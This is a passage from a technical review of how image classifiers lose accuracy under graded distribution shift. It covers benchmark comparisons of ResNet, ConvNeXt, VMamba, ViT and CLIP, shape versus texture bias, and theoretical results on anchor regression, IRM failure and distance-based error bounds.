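| ResNet-50 | 91 | 90 | 89 | 85 | 80 | 72 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-152 | 89 | 89 | 88 | 85 | 80 | 73 | 0.79 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 | 0.69 |
| VMamba-B | 91 | 91 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 | 0.57 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 87 | 86 | 82 | 77 | 69 | 0.93 |
| ViT-B/16, DeiT3 training | 91 | 91 | 90 | 88 | 84 | 79 | 0.61 |
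| ViT-B/16, larger labelled dataset | 90 | 90 | 89 | 86 | 82 | 75 | 0.72 |
| ViT-B/16, MAE pre-training | 92 | 92 | 91 | 88 | 84 | 78 | 0.73 |
| ViT-B/16, MoCo v3 pre-training | 92 | 92 | 91 | 88 | 85 | 79 | 0.67 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP zero-shot | 87 | 88 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 81 | 0.23 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP fine-tuned | 93 | 93 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 86 | 0.48 |

The averaged curves steepen gradually. ResNet-50 loses one point of accuracy in each of the first two steps, then 4, 5 and 8 in the next three. No network's accuracy falls close to chance, so the flat beginning is real but the series may stop before the steepest part.

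Dünkel and colleagues conclude that VMamba, a state-space model that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, is more robust than transformers and convolutional networks. But at scale 2.5 it is only one point more accurate than ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and DeiT3, a vision transformer with an improved training procedure, which are both at 79%. DeiT3 has a better relative error than ConvNeXt because it starts two points lower. When they adjusted for accuracy on real ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt came out ahead of DeiT3. With about 32,000 pictures per level, the sampling error is only about 0.2 points, but the study has only one trained network of each kind. On the noisy digits, networks trained in the same way differed by far more than 0.2 points under shift.

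Larger DeiT3 networks generally had lower relative errors, from 0.75 for the smallest to 0.58 for the largest, but they were also more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. With that accuracy held constant, the number of parameters correlated negatively with performance under shift (−0.36).

Dünkel and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 networks that differ in pre-training, the stage in which a network first learns its features. Supervised training on a larger labelled dataset reduced the relative error from 0.93 to 0.72. Two *self-supervised* methods, which learn from images without labels, did better using only the standard ImageNet pictures, with 0.67 for MoCo v3 and 0.64 for DINOv1. A third, MAE, scored 0.73. But DeiT3, which is supervised, reached 0.61 with the same architecture and dataset, so a good supervised training procedure can match the self-supervised ones. DINOv1's lead over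 MoCo v3 is also doubtful. Its listed accuracy is 84% at both scale 2 and scale 2.5, a pattern no similar network shows, and the supplement gives its relative error as 0.68, slightly worse than MoCo v3's.

CLIP has the flattest curve. Used zero-shot, its ViT-B/16 is six points less accurate than ConvNeXt on unshifted pictures but two points more accurate at scale 2.5, so the ranking of the two models depends on the scale tested. CLIP's training data contain many drawings, paintings and pictures in other styles, which may explain the flat curve. The benchmark's filter also relied partly on CLIP, so it may have removed some pictures that CLIP would have got wrong.

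### Where rankings change and failures cluster

Rankings change with severity more clearly within some individual shifts. Under the painting style, the standard ViT loses less accuracy than the other four architectures at a low scale and more at high scales. Under the cartoon style, the order stays the same at every scale. Dünkel and colleagues use a lenient test, treating two networks as tied if their accuracies lie within one standard error of each other's range, though some of the changes are larger. They found similar changes of rank when they used the ImageNet-C procedure to reduce contrast at seven levels, so the effect does not depend on generated pictures.

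Because each scene appears at every level, they can also record the *failure point*, the smallest scale at which classifier *f* gets an image of class *c* wrong:

$$s_{\text{fail}} = \min\{\,S : f(X(S)) \neq c\,\}$$

*X*(*S*) is the picture at scale *S*. If a classifier recognises a goose at scales 0.5 and 1 but not at 1.5, the failure point is recorded as 1.5, though with five levels the true value could lie anywhere between 1 and 1.5. A histogram of failure points shows how many pictures the classifier first gets wrong at each level. It can differ from the accuracy curve because a classifier may fail at 1.5 and be right again at 2, which raises accuracy at 2 but leaves the failure point at 1.5.

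Failures increase gradually as snow hides more of the object. With the cartoon style, most networks fail abruptly around scale 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suspect that classifiers begin to predict "comic book", an ImageNet class. If so, part of the jump comes from the scoring, which counts "comic book" as an error for a cartoon hen even though it is a defensible description of the picture. With the painting style, failures increase gradually for DeiT3 but rise sharply at scale 1.5 for ConvNeXt.

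They also tested a *diffusion classifier*, which picks the class for which a diffusion model best predicts the noise added to a picture. On about 12,000 pictures with snow or cartoon style, it lost 10.6 points on average, compared with 7 for a supervised ViT and 5 for MAE, and the gap widened as the shift grew stronger. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025), however, a diffusion classifier of the same type beat all but one of the ordinary classifiers on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of real drawings, so the weakness does not extend to every change of style.

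### Are equal steps of the adapter equal steps of shift?

The scale *s* is a generator setting and does not measure the amount of snow. People shown pictures from the benchmark could clearly identify the shift in 24% of them at scale 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. Because most pictures at scale 1 show no obvious shift, the flat start of the accuracy curves is only weak evidence of robustness.

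Dünkel and colleagues also used CLIP to check whether each step of 0.5 brought a picture closer to the description of the shift. It did in 73% of cases, and in the rest the shift did not measurably increase. But Ezra, Zisling and colleagues (2025), in *FreeSliders*, show examples where this kind of CLIP score wrongly favours a slider whose pictures barely change or change abruptly. They also found that equal steps in scale produce unequal changes in content, so a slider for age may skip whole age ranges.

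Image-editing research has documented the problem in more detail. *UniSlider* (Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues, 2026) describes *dead zones*, where moving a slider changes almost nothing, *jumps*, where a small movement transforms the picture, and *reversals*, where moving forward partly undoes the edit. *Measured Sliders* (2026) reports a monotonicity score of only 33.5% for the original Concept Sliders method when it controlled the direction of light. Neither study tested the adapters in CNS-Bench, and snow may be easier to control than light.

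These irregularities affect the shape of a curve more than the comparison between networks, since all networks are tested on the same pictures. If an adapter's effect jumps at some scale, every network can seem to fail suddenly there, as with the cartoon style. When only one network fails sharply, as ConvNeXt does on paintings, the adapter alone cannot be the reason. Averaging over 100 classes, each with its own adapter, also smooths the curve, because a scale of 1.5 may add light snow for one class and heavy snow for another.

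One remedy is to measure how much each picture has changed and respace the levels accordingly. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues do this with a measure of perceptual distance, but they point out that respacing cannot repair reversals, so they first train their adapter to move steadily away from the original picture. The levels of hand-made corruptions need checking too. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) converted ImageNet-C's five fog levels into equivalent visibility and got medians of 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 metres. Visibility fell at every step for only 52% of the images.

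### Comparisons with real images

Generated pictures can carry traces that real ones lack. In *GenSyn10* (2026), classifiers separated generated pictures from real CIFAR-10 photographs almost perfectly when they had been trained on pictures from the same generator. Such traces matter less for Friedman and Chowers, whose training and test pictures come from the same generator, than for CNS-Bench, whose classifiers were trained on real photographs. In CNS-Bench, measuring the drop in accuracy relative to unshifted generated pictures removes the effect of any trace that stays constant, but not of artefacts that grow with the adapter's scale.

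Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated weather shifts with OOD-CV, a set of real photographs of ten kinds of object. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training images and tested it on real and generated weather. Its accuracy on the generated pictures stayed at about 95% up to scale 1.5 and began to fall from scale 2, most of all in fog. On the real photographs, it scored 70.3% in snow, 66.2% in rain and 62.5% in fog, which was lower than its accuracy on the generated pictures even at the highest scale, 3.0. The real fog result comes from 24 photographs and has a standard error of about 10 points.

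Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to other differences in the real photographs, such as poor image quality and partly hidden objects. Their explanation is plausible, but these differences often accompany bad weather. The generated curve estimates how adding snow to an otherwise good picture affects accuracy, so it would poorly predict accuracy on a snowy day.

In a second check, on style, Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal parts generated pictures and real ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains real paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of objects, rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by two percentage points. The generated styles evidently share useful features with real ones, but this does not establish that a given scale matches a particular amount of real-world shift.

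Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, generated versions of chest X-rays and mammograms that changed attributes such as the scanner type while largely preserving the anatomy. Results on these images predicted performance on real shifted data substantially better than results on images degraded in conventional ways. The results on generated images matched the direction and relative size of the changes in accuracy and came closer to the real ranking of models.

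## Why accuracy curves collapse, decline steadily or cross

The curves measured so far have three shapes. On noisy digits, ERM's accuracy stays above 97% up to level 2 but falls to 22% by level 5. On the pictures that Friedman and Chowers generated, accuracy falls roughly in proportion to the distance from the training data. On coloured digits, accuracy changes linearly, and the lines for all classifiers that recognise the digits' shapes perfectly pass through one point.

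### What a further step of shift does to each image

Raising *e* on coloured digits makes misleading colours more common without making any individual picture harder to classify. Noise and generator settings change every picture, so each picture has its own failure point, the level at which the classifier first gets it wrong. If the classifier never recovers after that first mistake, accuracy at any level is the share of pictures whose failure points lie beyond that level. Accuracy then declines steadily if the failure points are spread evenly across levels, and collapses if many of them are close together. On that assumption, about three quarters of the noisy digits must have failure points between levels 2 and 5 for ERM.

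The shape of a curve also depends on its horizontal axis. Friedman and Chowers use nearest-neighbour distance, while the noisy-digit curves use the amount of noise. Independent noise adds to the *squared* distance between two images. Since a digit is already some distance from its nearest training image, mild noise barely increases that distance. The flat start of ERM's curve would therefore be shorter on a distance axis. The steep part would remain, because under stronger noise the distance grows almost as fast as the noise.

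As with Gaussian noise on digits, accuracy collapsed at a moderate level of shift when Li and colleagues darkened the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and added shot noise, as happens in poor light. The networks that did best under mild shift often did worse than others under strong shift.

### Attention maps of ERM and CAD

Failure points might bunch because a network relies on features that the shift destroys at about the same level. Li and colleagues looked for such features by comparing ERM and CAD, the worst and best methods at level 10 when they selected networks by worst-level accuracy. They applied Grad-CAM to each method's best network, both of which are highly accurate on clean digits. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps in a late layer by how strongly the predicted label's logit responds to them, then sums them into a heat map of the regions that support the prediction. From the maps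 of a few random digits at levels 0 and 7, they conclude that ERM relies on local details, which noise easily corrupts, while CAD relies more on the digit's overall structure.

The explanation is plausible, but the maps are weak evidence for it. They cover one network for each of two methods, which Li and colleagues chose because the methods' results were at opposite extremes. A heat map also shows which parts of an image a network relies on, but not what it detects there. The map could highlight a whole digit because the network uses the overall shape, or because it uses many small, unrelated details along the strokes.

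BagNets classify an image by adding up evidence from small patches, and they cannot use the spatial relations between distant parts. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports that a BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels reaches 70% top-five accuracy on ImageNet. Its heat map could cover an entire animal even though the network cannot relate the animal's distant parts. Cutting clean digits into pieces and shuffling them would test the digit networks more directly. If Li and colleagues are right, CAD should lose more accuracy than ERM on the shuffled digits.

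Li and colleagues also describe the relation between local features and labels as a spurious correlation that eventually breaks. This description doesn't distinguish between two cases that produce different curves. Noise removes a cue, so ERM's accuracy falls to chance, whereas on coloured digits the cue remains clear but comes to indicate the wrong label, so accuracy falls below chance.

### Texture and shape in photographs

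Studies of photographs have tested the role of local features by changing the images or the training data. Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that named one of the two objects, 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22% of a standard ResNet-50's. They then trained a ResNet-50 on *stylised* photographs, which a style-transfer network had repainted in the style of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. This training raised the network's share of shape answers to 81%.

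The stylised network was 60.2% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. But it beat the standard network in almost every case under graded distortions such as noise and reduced contrast, although it had never trained on any of them. The exception was blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the network had come to depend on sharp edges because paintings contain a lot of fine detail. The accuracy curves therefore crossed, as they did on noisy digits, and the experiment appeared to link robustness to the use of shape.

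In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 20 ImageNet classes, using either stylised photographs or edge maps, which keep an object's outlines and remove its texture. They then trained both kinds of network further on data that included natural photographs. On 400 images with conflicting shape and texture cues, the edge network classified 155 by shape, the stylised network 144 and a standard network 63. The edge network relied on shape at least as much as the stylised one, but only the stylised network was consistently more robust to corruption. The most robust network had trained on stylised edge maps blended with the original photographs, and the blending greatly reduced its use of shape.

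Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied training images produce the robustness and that greater use of shape is a by-product. They also took a network trained on normal photographs and used corrupted images to adjust only the scaling and offset in its normalisation layers, which improved robustness considerably. The network must already have had robust features but given them little weight. Similarly, in the experiment with slightly noisy digits, accuracy recovered with the features frozen once the linear classifier had trained on some noisy digits.

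Researchers still disagree about which local features matter. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of image information at a time. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture and 83% when they shuffled the image in a 3 by 3 grid, which breaks up the overall shape. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. The same architecture kept 62% with a newer training recipe.

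Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that smoothing and shuffling may remove different amounts of useful information. This is the problem of comparing severity levels across types of shift, and they propose a common scale:

$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{changed}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

*J* is the scatter between categories divided by the scatter within them, measured on a fixed set of handcrafted image features. An index of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before. At similar values of the index, all five convolutional networks tested kept less accuracy under blur, which suppresses texture, than under a smooth warping of the image, which suppresses shape. For the two transformations Jiang and colleagues used, this reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion. Vision transformers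 matched the convolutional networks under mild warping, but most kept more accuracy than those networks under strong warping.

Jiang and colleagues fitted the space in which they measure *J* to the same 800 clean images they used to calculate its clean value, with up to 512 components. This can exaggerate how well separated the clean categories are, so the index may partly measure how far an image has moved from its original.

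Texture matters little for the digits, which are plain strokes on a plain background. The contrast between 83% and 28% is more relevant because it shows that a network can still work without the overall arrangement of an object but fails once the object's parts are broken up. This supports Li and colleagues' account of ERM but not their account of CAD, because none of these studies tested a domain-generalisation method.

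### A model of two classifiers

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how reliance on fragile features could make two curves cross. Suppose there are two labels, and a classifier gives each image a score that is positive if the answer is right. The average score is *m*, the *margin*. Scores vary between clean images with standard deviation *s*, and noise of width σ adds independent variation of *k*σ, where *k* is the classifier's sensitivity to noise. Independent variances add up, so, with Φ again for the normal cumulative probability,

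$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{s^2 + k^2\sigma^2}}\right)$$

Let *m* = 1 for both classifiers. A uses fragile features that separate clean images very well (*s* = 0.3, *k* = 3). B uses sturdier features that separate them less well (*s* = 0.45, *k* = 1). Their accuracies in per cent are:

| σ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.96 | 99.86 | 99.1 | 93.2 | 85.4 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
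| B | 98.7 | 98.6 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 96.8 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

The curves cross where the two square roots are equal:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{s_B^2 - s_A^2}{k_A^2 - k_B^2} = \frac{0.2025 - 0.09}{9 - 1} \approx 0.014$$

This gives σ ≈ 0.12. Sensitivities of 3 and 1 are easy to obtain, because a classifier that averages the same evidence over nine times as many pixels as another is a third as sensitive to independent pixel noise.

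Clean accuracy is no guide to the crossing, because *k* drops out of the formula when σ = 0. A third classifier with *s* = 0.3 and *k* = 1 would be as accurate as A on clean images and better than both A and B at every other level. The start of the accuracy curve is hardly more useful, because σ is squared in the formula, so both curves begin flat. Error rates are more useful. Between σ = 0 and σ = 0.05, A's errors on 10,000 images rise from 4 to 14, while B's rise only from 131 to 136. ERM's error rate at level 2 was a similar early sign on the noisy digits.

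The model explains crossings better than it explains ERM's collapse. In a version with ten digits, the correct digit's score has to beat nine others, and all ten scores receive independent noise of the same size. Accuracy falls most steeply if noise causes all the errors. In that case, a classifier that starts from ERM's 97.3% at level 2 would still score about 51% at level 5, where the noise is 2.5 times as large. Allowing for the contrast lost to clipping lowers this figure to about 41%, but ERM scored 22%. Mixup scored 65%, well above the lowest accuracy the model predicts for it, which is just over 40%. Random noise in the scores could therefore explain Mixup's decline but not ERM's.

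Something else must therefore be lowering ERM's accuracy, possibly the grey background that clipped noise creates. This background changes every image in the same direction, so it may push the scores towards one or two digits instead of just scattering them. Counting how often a network predicts each digit at each level would test this.

### Anchor regression and the price of protection

The crossing in the two-classifier model depends on numbers chosen for the purpose. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) derive a similar trade-off for linear models that predict a number *Y* from measurements *X*. An *anchor* *A* records where the data come from, for instance which domain. For coefficients *b*, the prediction error is $Y - X^\top b$, and $P_A$ extracts the part of it that *A* can predict. The method chooses *b* to minimise

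$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left((\mathrm{Id} - P_A)(Y - X^\top b)\right)^2\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(P_A(Y - X^\top b)\right)^2\right]$$

where Id leaves the error unchanged. If *A* is a domain label, the first term measures variation within domains and the second measures the average error of each domain. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares, the counterpart of ERM, and a larger γ penalises differences between domains more heavily.

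The main theorem assumes that *X*, *Y* and any hidden variables *H* influence one another linearly, and that the anchor adds a shift *MA* to them, where *M* is a fixed matrix. The remaining noise is independent of *A*. In the test domain, some other shift *v* replaces *MA*. The quantity above then equals the largest mean squared error over all shifts that satisfy

$$vv^\top \preceq \gamma\, M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top$$

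Anchor regression gives the best possible protection against shifts in directions that already occur among the training domains, up to a strength set by γ, but its guarantee does not cover shifts in new directions.

One of Rothenhäusler and colleagues' examples has a single measurement, *X* = *A* + *H* + noise, and a target *Y* = *X* + 2*H* + noise. *A* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and *H* and both noise terms have variance 1. At test time, a constant *t* replaces *A*. Substituting into the equations gives the mean squared error

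$$(1-b)^2 t^2 + (3-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 1$$

| Method | *b* | *t* = 0 | *t* = 1 | *t* = 2 | *t* = 3 | *t* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (ignores differences between domains) | 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 12.0 | 28.0 |
| γ = 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| γ → ∞ (true causal effect) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Each of the four methods is the best over some range of shifts. The first method is best up to *t* = 0.63, least squares from there to 1.48, γ = 5 from there to 3.46, and the causal coefficient beyond that. *H* affects both *X* and *Y*, so *X* carries extra information about *Y* that improves predictions under mild shifts but worsens them under strong ones. Anyone choosing between these methods has to decide in advance how strong a shift to prepare for.

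None of these curves has a breaking point, because squared error grows smoothly with *t*. Accuracy can still fall abruptly if the growing error pushes many scores past a decision boundary at about the same value of *t*.

The theorem concerns shifts in averages, whereas pixel noise mainly increases spread. For that case, Rothenhäusler and colleagues recall an older result. If independent noise with average 0 and variance τ² disturbs every measurement at test time, the squared error of a linear model rises by

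$$\tau^2 \sum_j b_j^2$$

The square root of the sum corresponds to *k* in the two-classifier model, and the best protection is a penalty on large coefficients. Weight decay is such a penalty, but Li and colleagues trained the digit networks without it. It is unclear whether adding it would delay ERM's collapse, because the formula does not apply directly to networks with several layers.

### Why IRM can fail far from its training domains

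IRM aims at the last row of that table, a predictor that ignores everything unstable. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, examine when it can get there. They assume a label *y* of +1 or −1 and two groups of features:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\, \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\, \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The *invariant* features $z_c$ have the same relationship to the label in every domain, while the *environmental* features $z_e$ have a mean $\mu_e$ and a variance that change from domain to domain. An image is a function of both groups of features, and one could in principle recover them from it. Each domain has unlimited data, so any failure comes from the objective, not a shortage of images.

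If the function is linear, the optimal IRM solution excludes the environmental features only when there are more training domains than environmental features. With fewer domains, a predictor that uses environmental features can satisfy IRM's condition and have a lower training loss than the invariant predictor. Coloured digits loosely meet the requirement, with two training domains and one environmental feature, but photographs with hundreds of environmental features would need hundreds of domains.

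For non-linear functions, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves well only near the training data. It draws a ball around the environmental features of each training domain. Inside the balls it uses only invariant features, and outside them it does what ERM would do. With $d_e$ environmental features of variance 1 and any ε > 1, the share of training data outside the balls is at most

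$$p_\varepsilon = \exp\left(-\frac{d_e \min(\varepsilon - 1,\, (\varepsilon-1)^2)}{8}\right)$$

IRM's penalty shrinks with the square of this share, so the predictor looks almost perfectly invariant in training. Now suppose the test mean is far from the means of all *E* training domains, for both labels:

$$\|\mu_{\text{test}} - y\mu_e\| \geq (\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \delta)\sqrt{d_e}$$

The predictor then agrees with ERM on all but a share $q = \frac{2E}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\delta}e^{-\delta^2}$ of the test images. With 1,000 environmental features, two training domains, ε = 1.5 and δ = 2, the share $p_\varepsilon$ is about 3 in 100 trillion and $q$ is 2%. The required distance is about 102, roughly three times the typical distance between an image's environmental features and their mean. If the environmental features also point strongly enough to the wrong label in the test domain, the error rate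 exceeds 97.5% minus $q$. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend these results to related objectives, including the variance penalty of VREx.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists but does not show that training would find it. Its guarantee is weak when there are few environmental features. For one feature and ε = 2, the bound on the share outside the balls is 88%, so the theorem gives no reason to expect failure on coloured digits. It also does not explain IRM's early fall on noisy digits, which involve no misleading feature. The theorem mainly shows that a predictor can be almost perfectly invariant across the training domains and still fail completely a moderate distance away.

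### Error bounds based on distance

Other theorems limit the test error of any classifier by the distance between training and test data. In *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) start from a standard bound of this type:

$$L_{\text{test}}(f) \leq \hat{L}_{\text{train}}(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{F}\Delta\mathcal{F}} + O\left(\sqrt{d'/n}\right)$$

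Here *L* is the average loss, *n* the number of images and *d′* a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers 𝓕 is. For every pair of classifiers in the family, one compares how often the two disagree on images from each domain. The distance is twice the largest difference between the domains. A small distance guarantees that the shift can do little harm.

For neural networks, the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful. A flexible family is likely to contain two networks that agree on nearly all clean digits but disagree on nearly all visibly noisy ones. Half the distance is then close to 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100% at levels where ERM still classifies 97% of digits correctly. The distance is also the same for every network in the family. ERM and Mixup therefore get almost the same bound at level 5, because they share an architecture and test data and have almost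 the same training error, but ERM's accuracy is 22% and Mixup's is 65%.

Zou and colleagues derive an alternative that takes the trained network into account. They divide the possible inputs into *K* cells so that, within a cell, the network's loss on any input differs by at most ε from its loss on a training image. If the loss never exceeds *M*, then with probability 1 − δ

$$L_{\text{test}} \leq \hat{L}_{\text{train}} + M\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\frac{n_i^{\text{train}}}{n} - \frac{n_i^{\text{test}}}{n}\right| + 2\varepsilon + 3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

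where $n_i$ counts the images in cell *i*. A shift that leaves every image in its cell adds nothing to the sum, which offers one way to understand the flat start of many accuracy curves. Once the test images move into cells with no training images, the sum reaches 2 and the bound is again empty.

The number of cells is a problem in practice. With 60,000 images, *M* = 1 and 95% confidence, the last term alone exceeds 1 at about 4,800 cells. Separating only dark from light at each of the 784 pixels in a digit image would create 2⁷⁸⁴ cells. Using fewer, larger cells shrinks the last term but raises ε, because the loss can vary more within each cell.

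Even a much tighter bound would only show how much shift a network can safely tolerate, not where it breaks down, because a network can remain accurate under much larger shifts than its guarantee covers. The value of ε also depends on the loss on images outside the training set, which is what one wants to predict. Zou and colleagues therefore bound ε by the *sharpness* of the trained network, a measure of how quickly the training loss rises when the weights change. Sharpness can be computed from training data alone, but their proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed.
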